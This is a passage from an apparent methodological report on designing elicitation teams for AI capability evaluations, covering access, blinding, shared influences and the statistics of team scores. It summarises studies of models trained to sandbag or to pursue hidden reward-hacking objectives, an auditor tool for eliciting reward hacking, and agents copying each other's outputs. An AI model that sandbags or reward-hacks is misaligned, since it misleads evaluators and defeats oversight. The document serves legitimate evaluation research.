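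Developers may not want to give model weights to several randomly chosen teams. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise in which outsiders can run any procedure on the model through an interface but can't copy its weights. This would also keep teams from accidentally testing a worse copy of the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators who host a model themselves may unintentionally run a version degraded by compression or configuration errors. That could lower the score of a team that has the weights. The Network recommends comparing results on a few tasks with the developer's published scores and recording whether safeguards were on or off.

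Information about the model or the test can change results even when access stays the same. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) studied Petri, a program in which one AI model (the auditor) invents scenarios to bring out a behaviour in another (the target), and other models rate the result from 1 to 10. The study tried four pairings of auditor and target, with 20 runs per pairing in each condition. One of the behaviours was reward hacking, which here meant completing an impossible coding task through an unintended workaround.

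Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the average reward-hacking rating from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairings already had ratings near the minimum. Giving the auditor records of the target's past behaviour on a related benchmark raised the rating in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. But most of this increase remained when the auditor received only the abstract of the paper describing that benchmark, so it came mostly from telling the auditor what to look for.

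Neither resource had a consistent effect on the two other behaviours, sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions, and the records made no clear difference when Slater and colleagues described reward hacking in different words. The reason the codebase lowered the ratings is also unclear. It may have limited the auditor's imagination, or the more realistic scenarios may have made the target less likely to cheat.

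Information can also change which behaviours a tester finds without changing the total much. In one condition, Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent summaries of earlier test conversations with the model. The agent's overall success rate fell slightly, from 35.5% to 30.9%. However, it recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, and a strong concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60.

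If only the teams with fine-tuning access receive a paper about the ability under test, they may score higher because of the paper rather than the access. Organisers should therefore give every team the same documents, or vary the documents separately from access.

### Separate teams or one team with growing access

An organiser can assign separate teams to each access level or raise one team's access in steps. Separate teams don't carry over what they learned at a lower level, but they differ in skill, so each level needs at least two.

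*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game in which teams try to identify a trait deliberately trained into a model. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary, three of the four teams detected the hidden objective, a form of reward hacking. The techniques included having the model continue raw text and having it write the user's next message. Both require more than a chat window, though not access to the model's internals.

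Three successes out of four are weak evidence about the effect of access. When exactly one of four teams fails a game, luck alone would make it the one team with less access a quarter of the time.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) instead raised one team's access in two recorded steps. The team had to judge which of five models were sandbagging (hiding some of their ability during tests); two were. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try prompts and measure the models' internal activity. In the second, it had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models. Nobody told the team its results between phases.

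| Model | Sandbagging? | Team's probability of sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The number of correct judgements rose from one to two. Training helped the team judge correctly that Cedar was hiding its ability and Maple was not. Cedar's scores jumped after it was trained on a single correct example. But the team became less sure about Oak, which it had judged correctly before. Oak hid its ability only on InterCode-CTF, the set of hacking puzzles, and the team ran out of time to train it on those. When Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on them after the game, its score rose by 35 points. The second phase therefore measured what the team could find with training in 80 hours, which was less than training could reveal with more time.

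They also say that having only one testing team made it hard to judge each method's potential. In the first phase, for example, measurements of internal activity had correctly pointed to Cedar, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on them. A second team with the same access might have acted on them, which would have shown the organiser that the problem lay with the first team and not with the method.

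A team that wants the highest score can train every model and keep any improvement, but a team looking for sandbagging must also work out why a score rose. Training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the team continued to misjudge it. Training on one example of the relevant task recovered the hidden ability of both sandbagging models, though for Oak only after the game. The team's two correct judgements out of five therefore understate how useful training access could be for elicitation.

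Gains from training can also exaggerate how much ability a model was hiding. Training raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by 35 points, but its makers could recover only 13 by switching off the sandbagging. In a tic-tac-toe test, most models reached nearly 100% after training on one winning game, because the opponent always played the same moves and the models could repeat the example. The tasks used to score fine-tuning teams must therefore be separate from the training examples and different enough that a memorised answer won't work.

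Raising one team's access in steps keeps its skill roughly constant, but the team also gains time and practice at each step. The steps can't be reversed, because a team that has seen what a trained model can do will probably write better prompts afterwards. To allow for practice, the organiser can give a second team the same extra time without the extra access and subtract its gain from the first team's, much as in the second phase suggested for assigned methods. The organiser can then give the second team the extra access too and see whether it makes a similar gain.

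## Keeping teams blind to each other

Teams that start with different methods, software and access can still end up doing much the same thing if one posts a trick that works and the rest adopt it. Blinding prevents this by hiding the other teams' methods and scores from each team until the organiser has recorded that team's result.

An error in the task files, a hint from the organiser or a new release of a library that several teams use can also affect teams that have no contact with each other. Anything that reaches several teams at once, including a message between them, is a common influence. Some do harm, but others, such as the correction of a faulty task, are worth keeping.

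### A third term in the joint miss rate

The models in the earlier sections assume that teams are completely separate, so two teams' misses on any given task are independent. In *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, Salako and Strigini (2013) drop this assumption and treat a common influence as a random event, S, that turns out the same way for both teams.

Let θA(x, s) be the probability that a team using method A misses task x when the influence has outcome s, and let θA(x) be the average of this over all the outcomes. Once the outcome is fixed, the teams miss x independently, so both miss it with probability θA(x, s)θB(x, s). Averaging over the outcomes gives

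**P(both miss x) = θA(x)θB(x) + Covₛ(θA(x, S), θB(x, S))**

and averaging over the tasks gives

**P(both miss) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB) + E[Covₛ(θA, θB)]**

The first two terms, from Littlewood and Miller, are the rate if misses were independent and a correction for tasks that are hard for both methods. The third term, which is new, is positive if the influence tends to help or hinder both teams on the same task, and negative if it tends to help one while hindering the other.

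Suppose two teams use the same prompt library, and its latest release is equally likely to be sound or faulty. Each team has a 20% chance of missing a particular task if the release is sound and an 80% chance if it is faulty. Each team then misses the task half the time, but both miss it 34% of the time, compared with 25% if their misses were independent. If one team misses, the release was probably faulty, so the other team's chance of a miss rises from 50% to 68%.

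Only influences with an uncertain outcome contribute to the third term. Teams whose members went to similar schools and read the same reference books may have the same blind spots, but Salako and Strigini count these as part of θ because they make certain tasks hard even for teams in perfect isolation. Blinding can't remove them, so an organiser has to recruit different people or assign different methods.

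### When separate influences are better than a shared one

Salako and Strigini prove that when two teams use the same method, replacing an influence they share with two separate ones, each with the same odds as the original, never raises the joint miss rate. Because the methods are the same, the covariance on each task is a variance, which can't be negative, and separating the influences removes it. In the example, giving each team its own library with the same odds of a fault would cut the joint miss rate from 34% to 25%.

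Giving each team its own library also makes the spread of scores more informative. Suppose a library has a one in two chance of being faulty, and a faulty library lowers a team's score by 20 points. If five teams share one library, they all lose 20 points or none do, and the spread is the same either way. If each team has its own library and the faults are independent, the average loss is still 10 points, but the losses vary between teams with a standard deviation of 10 points. Because variances add, scores that would otherwise have a standard deviation of 10 points now have one of about 14. The chance that all five teams lose 20 points falls from one in two to one in 32.

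This result depends on the separate influences being as good as the shared one. If each team hurriedly wrote its own library and 80% of these were faulty, each team would miss the task 68% of the time and both would miss it 46% of the time, which is worse than sharing one. Salako and Strigini give the example of testing two programs on the same test cases. Generating separate cases for each program by the same method would help, but dropping that stage of testing could make both programs worse.

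When the teams use different methods, the proof also requires that the influence never help one team while hindering the other, whatever the task and the other influences. More precisely, the covariance must never be negative. A change of deadline probably meets this condition, because extra time should help both teams on every task.

If the covariance is negative instead, the organiser should keep the shared influence. Suppose a task requires a debugger and the organiser has only one to lend. If a single coin toss decides which team gets it, the two teams never both miss the task for lack of a debugger. With a separate toss for each team, both would go without a quarter of the time. Salako and Strigini's own example is a manager who lets two teams choose their algorithms freely as long as they choose different ones. The lottery for assigning methods works the same way, since one draw determines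 every team's method and ensures that the methods differ.

The case for mixing methods holds even when teams share common influences. Salako and Strigini show that, even then, if two teams using method A would do as well together as two teams using method B, one team of each would do at least as well. But this result gives only the direction of the effect, not its size. It also doesn't settle whether teams should be able to message each other, because that depends on whether the messages correct more errors than they spread.

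### The case against full isolation

Salako and Strigini report that Boeing decided against diverse application software for the 777 because isolating the programming teams would have impeded communication. Bernd, a contributor to a pilots' forum, quotes the argument from a 1998 paper by Y. C. Yeh on the aircraft's flight-control computers. Yeh writes that, in Boeing's experience, errors most often come from requirements that are wrong or that programmers misinterpret. Close contact between programmers and the engineers who write the requirements reduces misinterpretation and lets the programmers point out problems while the engineers are still writing. Yeh argues that diverse design rules out both benefits because it keeps the two groups apart.

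*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes experiments that support Yeh's point about requirements. In a German experiment with reactor-protection software, 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, and 10 of those 12 were among the 18 faults that remained after testing. In another reactor project, with experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland, every fault found by testing the programs against one another came from omissions or ambiguities in the specification.

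Salako and Strigini reply that an organiser can preserve diversity without isolating the teams completely. Yeh values contact between programmers and the people who write the requirements, and each team can have that without talking to the other teams. The requirements writers could still pass on one team's ideas. If a team asks whether it should treat a task as a search problem and the organiser sends everyone a clarification that mentions search, the other teams may adopt the same approach.

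Later experiments on diverse software used a formal version of this compromise. When someone found a problem in the specification, a coordinator sent the revision to every team and checked that each had acted on it. In the first experiment to use this procedure, only two of 93 faults were common faults that came from the specification. One arose from illegible text and the other from a team's failure to respond to a change. After the organisers tightened the procedure, no specification faults were found after acceptance testing in the next experiment, although its tests were also much more extensive. Bishop adds that the original specification must be good, or the coordinator may be overwhelmed. Teams asked an average of 150 questions each in one experiment and 11 in another.

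AI tests contain the same kind of error. In the joint cybersecurity test that Seah and colleagues describe, the instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. On another task, both models failed all ten attempts. In the case the testers examined, the model couldn't download a file that an ordinary browser could reach. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's, although a more capable model might have worked around many of them.

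If several teams had received the misnamed file, it would have lowered all their scores. A team that quietly fixed the error would then have gained points that looked like better elicitation. Sending every team a correction removes both problems. The correction influences all the teams, but it makes their scores more accurate and need not reveal anyone's method.

### What happened when agents saw each other's work

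In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) measured how the spread of AI agents' estimates changes once the agents receive feedback and see one another's work. They gave 150 coding agents, 100 running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Claude Opus 4.6, the same ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Each agent tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed, choosing its own measures and estimating an average yearly change.

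The agents worked in isolated software containers. In trial runs without this isolation, some agents found other agents' outputs and copied them. An organiser who uses AI agents as elicitation teams should therefore give them separate file systems and accounts, rather than just telling them to work alone.

In the first stage of the experiment, the agents worked independently. In the second, they revised their reports after written criticism from two AI reviewers, and in the third, they revised them again after reading the five highest-rated reports. The table shows the first-stage results. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the estimates, in percent per year.

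| Subject of hypothesis | Interquartile range, all agents | Range among agents making the same choice | Dominant choice | Variance it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 1.45–2.73 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Quoted gap between buying and selling prices | 0.43 | 0.003–0.11 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |
| Realised gap between those prices | 5.28 | 1.26–3.26 | How to weight trades | 14% |
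| Trading volume | 10.69 | 0.11–0.25 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility | 0.54 | 0.005–0.12 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
| Price impact of trades | 10.34 | 1.35–2.59 (6.98 in one group of six agents) | Type of measure | 62% |

For trading volume, almost the whole spread came from whether agents counted dollars or shares. Agents that counted dollars typically found volume rising by 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares typically found it falling by 4.6%. On market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation (whether one price change helps predict the next), while every Opus agent used a different measure, the variance ratio.

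The first stage also shows how agreement can mislead. All 150 agents fitted a trend by ordinary least squares, and none used the relative-change approach that 58% of human teams had chosen in an earlier study. Gao and Xiao suggest that this may be partly due to the agents' instructions, which asked for an average change per year. If so, the organisers had introduced a common influence that isolating the agents from one another could not have removed. Gao and Xiao also ran 35 agents built on OpenAI's Codex through the first stage. Of these, 34 measured volume in shares, and the interquartile range for volume was only 1.7. The one agent that measured it in dollars found volume rising by 5.8% a year.

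Peer review changed many of the analyses but hardly affected the spread. Although 42% of the agents changed measures, the interquartile range changed by less than 11% for every hypothesis. Across the six hypotheses, 28% of estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it.

Seeing the top-rated reports had a much larger effect. Within the groups of agents that converged on one type of measure, the interquartile range fell by 80–99%. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio, the measure used in the top-rated reports. On volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for agents to switch in both directions and concluded that they were mostly imitating what they had read.

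The collapse did not extend to the spread across all 150 agents, because agents using different types of measure still disagreed. That spread widened for some hypotheses and narrowed for others. There was no comparison group that revised its reports a third time without seeing the best ones, but practice alone probably doesn't explain the collapse, since the previous round of revision had left the spread almost unchanged.

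In this experiment, nobody could check whether dollars or shares were the right measure of volume, but in elicitation a program can often check whether a model has solved a task. A team that copies a successful method may therefore get a higher score that is genuine. Copying makes the spread of scores less informative, but it doesn't make the best score less valid.

Gao and Xiao based their design on a study of people. In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber, Holzmeister and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams of finance researchers test six hypotheses on the same market data. The variation between teams was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis. The stages of feedback reduced this variation, unlike the AI reviews. The teams also saw highly rated papers during those stages, so some of the reduction may have come from imitation. Organisers who use human teams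 should expect feedback to bring the teams' results closer together, whether or not it makes them more accurate.

The human study took 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years of work. The agents took about 25 hours and cost $1,558 for all three stages. At that price, an organiser could afford to run one group of agents in isolation and another with shared reports, and so directly measure the effect of copying.

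Gao and Xiao tried a cheaper approach after many of their agents rediscovered the same few choices. One agent lists the reasonable choices in an analysis, a second rejects the invalid ones, and a third runs combinations of the rest. An organiser could do something similar with prompts and tools, but the result would depend on one agent's list. When Gao and Xiao applied the approach to a published study, one model's list included a control for existing trends, and the published conclusion held in 10% of the analyses. A model from another company never proposed that control, and the conclusion held in 46%.

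### Removing accidental differences

Blind teams can also differ in ways that nobody intended. In the 2024 pilot by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples for the GSM8K mathematics problems and had it reason step by step, and two used the same eight examples. Even so, the accidental differences in token limits and answer extraction described in the first section spread their scores over 6.5 points. This was about two-thirds of the range that deliberately different prompts produced on the SQuAD2.0 reading test.

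Answer extraction is part of scoring, so the organiser should use the same extraction program for every team. A token limit affects what the model produces, so the organiser has to decide in advance whether teams may choose their own. If they may, a team that sets the limit too low has made an elicitation mistake, and the spread of scores should reflect it. If every team is supposed to use the same limit, a different value is a fault in the set-up.

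The institutes in the joint cybersecurity test separated these two kinds of difference more carefully. They first ran the same baseline, with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and access to a command line and Python. Each institute then changed one setting and kept the others constant. The prompt comparisons used a temperature of 1.0, so the institutes ran a second baseline at that temperature.

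Even a deliberate change may not create the intended difference. When the testers removed either the Python tool or the command-line tool, the models could still use the other one to run the same code or commands. Success rates fell only slightly, although the models used far more tokens. An organiser who compares teams with and without a tool should check the logs to see whether the model without it found another way to do the same thing.

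Sometimes the tasks themselves have to differ. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes a joint test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Seah and colleagues report a later test of the same kind, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Its tasks were translated from one English set, native speakers checked the translations, and the people who judged the answers used common guides.

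Despite these precautions, one model appeared 8 percentage points safer in Farsi than in English on the tasks about sensitive information. The Canadian contributors concluded that it only appeared safer because it was less able in Farsi to use the tools that the unsafe instructions required. The judges had applied the same rules in both languages, but a pass could reflect caution in English and inability in Farsi. Elicitation teams that adapt tasks to their own software could cause a similar problem, so the organiser should supply the task files and approve any changes to them.

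### A protocol with two rounds

The following procedure keeps teams' methods separate while allowing the organiser to correct shared errors.

1. **Fix the common conditions.** The organiser chooses the model version, hosting, task files, scoring program and budget, and lists the settings that teams may change. Each team files a plan before it gets access to the model.
2. **Check the set-ups.** Every team runs the same simple toolchain on a few practice tasks. If the results differ by more than noise, the organiser finds the cause and fixes it.
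3. **Run a sealed round.** Each team works in its own environment and sends its results and logs only to the organiser. There is no live leaderboard.
4. **Send task corrections to everyone.** Teams send questions to the organiser alone. If a task is faulty, all the teams receive the same correction at the same time and confirm that they have applied it. The organiser answers no questions about methods.
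5. **Record the first results.** The organiser scores every team's logs with the same program and stores the task-by-task results before any team sees another's.
6. **Run an open round.** The teams share their methods, logs and scores, then receive equal extra budgets. The organiser records any gains separately from the first results.

The first step follows the guidance of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which treats preregistration as best practice. The Network also advises evaluators to label each version of a test so that they can trace every result to its version. These labels are especially useful when a correction arrives halfway through a round. Teams that have already attempted the faulty task should run it again, with extra budget for the rerun. If the correction reveals part of the solution, the organiser should drop the task for every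 team.

Someone who hasn't seen the teams' logs should write the corrections, because they are less likely to pass on one team's approach. For example, they can correct the file's name to encrypt.py, but saying that the file is easier to read with Python would hint at a method.

A live leaderboard suits a contest like Palisade's, but it would influence all the teams even if it showed only scores. A team with 51 points that sees another with 74 learns that much more is possible, and may keep working or change its approach. The leading team may stop early. Both reactions would narrow the spread without the organiser learning anything about the model.

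Suppose three teams score 51, 63 and 74 in the sealed round and together solve 77 of the 100 tasks. In the open round, their scores rise to 73, 76 and 79. If the organiser reported only the open-round scores, the range would be 6 points instead of 23, and the teams would seem to agree closely when they had mostly copied each other.

Some of the gain may come from the extra time and money, as when one team's access grows in steps. A fourth team that gets the same extra budget but stays blind to the others allows a rough correction, though with only one such team the correction could easily be off by several points.

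The organiser should also check which tasks account for the gains. If a team solves a task that another team had already solved in the sealed round, it has probably copied a method, and the organiser learns little new about the model. But suppose the teams together now solve 80 tasks, including three that none of them had solved before. If repeat runs confirm those successes and the teams didn't need the extra budget for them, then all three teams had missed tasks that the model could already do, which the spread of the sealed scores could not have shown.

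## Inferring headroom from the pattern of scores

After the sealed round, the organiser has every team's score and a record of which tasks each team got the model to solve. Some of the variation between scores comes from luck, and the organiser has to subtract that part before drawing conclusions from the rest.

### Removing run-to-run noise

Luck can affect scores a lot. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), AI agents repeatedly attempted the same tasks with existing neuroscience data. Between runs, the grade changed by at least one level on over 20% of subtasks, and by three levels, from a match to an incorrect answer, on about 5%.

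The organiser can measure this noise by running each team's finished toolchain M times on the same tasks. Let σ² be the variance between runs of one toolchain, averaged over the teams. Let τ² be the variance between teams that would remain however often the runs were repeated. Averaging M runs leaves noise with a variance of σ²/M in each team's result, so

**variance of the team averages = τ² + σ²/M**

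Subtracting σ²/M gives an estimate of τ². Statisticians call this a random-effects model because it treats the teams as random draws from all the teams the organiser might have hired.

Suppose four teams average 48, 51, 54 and 59 over five runs each, and runs of the same toolchain have a standard deviation of 4 points. (The numbers in this section's examples are invented.) The team averages have a variance of 22. Noise accounts for 16/5 = 3.2 of it, which leaves 18.8, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 points between teams. With one run per team, noise would have contributed 16 and made up nearly half the variance.

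The estimate of τ² sometimes comes out negative. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), which uses the same method to compare ways of evolving AI agents, reports zero in such cases. This happened in 9 of its 117 configurations. A negative value means the teams' scores differed no more than they would by luck alone. There may still be a real difference between the teams, because noisy runs can hide a small gap.

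Rerunning a team's finished toolchain shows how much the score varies because of randomness in the model's outputs, but not how much it depends on what the team happened to discover. A team that found a useful trick might have missed it on another attempt. AI agents acting as teams can start from scratch several times, which would measure this variation too. Human teams can't, because they remember what worked.

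### How little four teams can establish

Extra runs can't make up for a shortage of teams. If team scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for their standard deviation is about 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate with four teams, and about 0.69 to 1.8 times with ten. For the estimate of 4.3 points, the interval is roughly 2.5 to 16 points with four teams and 3 to 8 with ten.

The same uncertainty affects any forecast of what more teams would achieve. A fifth team from the same population has a one-in-five chance of beating the first four, since each of the five is equally likely to be the best. The size of the gain depends on the standard deviation. On average, the best of four normally distributed scores is 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54. Six more teams would typically raise the best score by about half a standard deviation, or 2 points in the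 example, but anything from 1 to 8 points is consistent with the interval. The gain here would probably be smaller than is typical, because 59 is already high for the best of four.

This forecast applies only to adding more teams of the same kinds. If every team in the population lacks a network connection, hiring more of them will not reveal what the model could do with a network connection.

### Dividing the spread by method, tools and access

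To find out why teams' scores differ, the organiser can vary several factors at once, as long as each option for one factor is paired with each option for the others. For example, eight teams could cover every combination of two methods, two sets of tools and two access levels.

| Network tools | Safeguards | Prompt optimisation | Expert decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | On | 40 | 47 |
| No | Off | 44 | 45 |
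| Yes | On | 53 | 51 |
| Yes | Off | 63 | 69 |

Teams with network tools averaged 15 points more than teams without them. Removing the safeguards added 7.5 points on average, and the average gap between methods was 3 points. But removing the safeguards added 14 points for teams with network tools and only 1 point for teams without them, perhaps because a model that can't reach another machine is asked to do little that it would refuse.

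Tools account for 65% of the variance in these scores, access for 16%, the combination of the two for 12% and method for 3%. The remaining 4% corresponds to differences of about 3 points between teams, so the 3-point gap between methods could easily be due to chance. The percentages also depend on which options the organiser chose. If the organiser had compared two similar agent programs instead of network and no network, the share for tools might have fallen to almost nothing.

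When each factor has only two options, the difference between their average scores is a better summary than an estimate of the standard deviation across methods or tools in general, because the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from two values runs from about 0.45 to 32 times the estimate.

Bulut's analysis of coding agents shows how hard it is to separate the effects of models and toolchains when few of them overlap. Over all 166 runs, the underlying model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the toolchain for 38% and the particular pairing for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one toolchain, so the split depended largely on the statistical assumptions. Among the 35 runs in which models and toolchains overlapped, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%, though the interval for the toolchain's share still ran from 2% to 39%.

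Elicitation has the same problem if the only team that fine-tunes is also the only one with network tools. It helps if teams share a few options. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* could separate the effects of toolchains from those of benchmarks largely because one of its toolchains ran on eight benchmarks.

When the organiser can't run every combination, the same statistical model can predict the missing scores, including the score for the best method with the best tools. Bulut tested such predictions on 36 runs whose AI model and toolchain had each appeared in other runs but never together. The average error was 7.4 percentage points, no better than averaging the scores from the same AI model's other runs. A predicted gain of 5 points from an untried combination is therefore a reason to try it, but not much evidence of headroom.

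### A Bayesian example

Everything so far concerns differences between teams. To say anything about a shortfall they share, the organiser needs a judgement about how often such teams would agree if headroom were large. Bayes' rule turns that judgement into a probability:

**odds of large headroom after = odds before × P(agreement if large) / P(agreement if small)**

In this example, "large" headroom means at least 10 points above the best score, and "agreement" means four teams scoring within three points of one another. The organiser initially believes there is a 50% chance of large headroom.

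| | Similar teams | Diverse teams |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of agreement if headroom is small | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Chance of agreement if headroom is large | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Chance of large headroom after agreement | 44% | 20% |
| Chance of large headroom after disagreement | 75% | 80% |

Similar teams usually agree whether headroom is small or large, so their agreement lowers the chance of large headroom only from 50% to 44%. Diverse teams agree slightly less often than similar teams when headroom is small, because they make more varied mistakes, and much less often when it is large, because some of them will probably have avoided whatever is holding the others back. Their agreement therefore lowers the chance from 50% to 20%.

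The estimate also depends on what the organiser believed beforehand. An organiser who initially thought large headroom was 80% likely would still think it 50% likely after diverse teams got similar scores.

Doubt about whether the teams are diverse also raises the result. If the organiser thinks the teams are equally likely to be diverse or as alike as the similar teams, the chances of agreement become 0.85 and 0.45, and the result is 35% instead of 20%. The organiser can reduce this doubt by comparing which tasks the teams missed, as described in the section on common failures.

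Nobody has measured these probabilities for real elicitation teams. An organiser could estimate them roughly by giving the same teams several models with deliberately hidden abilities, like those in *The Elicitation Game*, and counting how often the teams' scores agree while much of the ability is still hidden. Estimates from a handful of trials would have wide margins of error but would be better than guesses.

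### Reading the four patterns

Close scores from similar teams are the most common result in the example and the least useful. They mainly help by making it less likely that one team's bug has distorted the result. The organiser should next add a different kind of team rather than a fifth similar one.

Close scores from diverse teams are the best evidence of small headroom that a spread can provide. In the example, they still leave a 20% chance of a large shared shortfall. The organiser can look for such a shortfall by asking what all the teams had in common.

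When similar teams get very different scores, one team has probably made a mistake or had much better luck. Repeated runs will show whether it was luck, and a mistake may be visible in the logs, as it was for Singapore's mathematics score in the 2024 pilot. If the teams agree closely once the mistake is fixed, the organiser should treat them like any other similar teams that agree, because fixing one team's bug doesn't show what all the teams are missing.

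A wide spread from diverse teams is the most informative about causes, provided the teams combine methods, tools and access levels in different ways. It shows how much the lower-scoring teams understate the model's capability, but not how far the best team is from the ceiling. If a missing network connection explains the whole spread, the best team with a connection may already have reached the ceiling. The 80% in the table reflects an assumption that teams' scores differ mostly when there is more capability to find. To test that assumption, the organiser can combine the approaches that worked and see whether the best score rises.

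### Equal totals and different tasks

The four patterns rely on total scores, but teams can get similar totals by solving different tasks. Suppose the organiser groups 100 tasks by what they require.

| Tasks | Number | A | B | C | D | Solved by at least one team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local puzzles | 40 | 36 | 35 | 30 | 34 | 39 |
| Network tasks | 25 | 0 | 2 | 15 | 3 | 16 |
| Long projects | 20 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 14 |
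| Specialist knowledge | 15 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| Total | 100 | 51 | 51 | 50 | 50 | 80 |

Together the teams solved 80 tasks, 29 more than the best team, although their totals differ by only 1 point. An organiser who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that diverse teams agreed. Team C does well on network tasks and team A on long projects, which suggests that a toolchain with both strengths would score well above the best team's 51.

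The figure of 80 needs some caution because four teams get four chances at every task. If four runs of team A's toolchain would together solve 60 tasks, then 20 of the 80 are due to differences between teams, and team A could solve the other 60 alone with more attempts. Using all four toolchains also costs about four times as much as using one, so the ceiling may be lower than 80 if it assumes a single team's budget.

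The task-by-task results also give an estimate of how many new tasks another team would solve, which is the number of tasks that exactly one team solved divided by the number of teams. With 20 such tasks and four teams, removing a random team would lose 5 tasks on average. A fifth team from the same population should add no more than that on average, because each new team tends to solve fewer new tasks than the one before. With 40 such tasks, the figure would be 10, and it would be far too early to stop adding teams.

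Statistics based on averages can miss this kind of disagreement. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) tested methods borrowed from wargaming for AI judges to grade submissions. The combination of grading method and toolchain explained 0.0% of the variance in the judges' average odds, yet judges using different combinations clearly disagreed about individual submissions. Similarly, an organiser who splits only the total scores by method, tools and access could find no interaction even when the individual tasks have a strong one.

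### When variety strengthens a conclusion

The idea that diverse teams provide better evidence than similar ones is an instance of what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis: other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, found exceptions to the thesis, which they developed further in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*.

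In their model, a reliable instrument always reports the truth, and an unreliable one gives positive reports at random. In the simplest case, the instrument tests the hypothesis directly. Suppose an instrument has a 10% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive report 20% of the time. Two positive reports multiply the odds of the hypothesis by 2.4 if they come from separate instruments and by 3.8 if they come from the same one. An unreliable instrument would rarely give two positives in a row, so the repetition is also evidence that the instrument is reliable.

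This exception is unlikely to matter for elicitation. In the simple case above, repeating one instrument is better only if an unreliable instrument gives a positive report less than half the time. If the hypothesis is that the model can do no more, a positive report is a low score, and a weak team gets low scores almost every time.

Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replace the random device with a biased one that gives the same answer whatever the truth. Such a device is more like a team without a network connection. In their comparisons, two sources that can fail for unrelated reasons always provide stronger support than two that are either both reliable or both unreliable.

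Testing two different consequences of a hypothesis can also give weaker evidence than testing one consequence twice. Suppose a source has a 50% chance of being biased and is equally likely to be biased in either direction. Each consequence holds half the time if the hypothesis is true and a tenth of the time if it is false. Two positive reports from this source on the same consequence multiply the odds by 1.67, but positive reports on two different consequences multiply them by only 1.47. Even a true hypothesis would produce both consequences only a quarter of the time, so bias becomes a more likely explanation for the reports. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best "an exception-prone rule of thumb". Organisers therefore have another reason to give teams a common set of tasks rather than assume that different tasks make for stronger evidence.

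In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes derive an exception differently, by considering a source that may be biased but whose reports still depend on the truth. Two reports from the same source are then stronger evidence than two from different sources if the biased version would distinguish true hypotheses from false ones better than the unbiased version does.

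Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), gives an account that is easier to apply when choosing teams. A new source adds useful variety if it can rule out an explanation that the earlier ones did not rule out. The sources don't have to be unrelated or very different. Schupbach's main example is Robert Brown's discovery in 1827 that pollen grains jiggle in water. Brown saw the same motion in grains from other plants, which ruled out the shape of the first pollen as the cause. He then saw it in powdered minerals and even a fragment of the Sphinx, which ruled out a life force. These experiments were nearly identical apart from the particles.

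An organiser can use other teams' scores to test explanations for a low score. Suppose the first team scores 51, and the organiser thinks there is a 50% chance that the model can't do better, a 20% chance that the cause is a missing network connection, a 20% chance that it is refusals, and a 10% chance that it is something nobody has thought of. If a team with a network connection also scores 51, that rules out the missing connection, and the chance that the model can't do better rises to 62.5%. If a team working without safeguards also scores 51, that rules out refusals, and the chance rises to 83%. It can't go higher on this evidence, because no team was chosen to test the unknown cause.

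Ruling out causes one at a time can mislead when two of them act together. In the eight-team example, removing the safeguards made almost no difference until the model also had a network. If the two new teams had each changed only one thing, the organiser might have dismissed refusals as a cause too soon. At least one team should therefore make all the promising changes at once.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account for cases like Brown's but doubts that it extends to many cases in which several scientific models agree. If several models of an epidemic all predict that a policy will work, the policy's real success explains their agreement only if we assume that the models represent the real world well enough. Similarly, when elicitation teams agree about a simulated computer network, we can use their scores to judge what the AI model could do to a real company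 only if we assume that the simulation represents the company's network well enough.

### What team traits failed to explain in human studies

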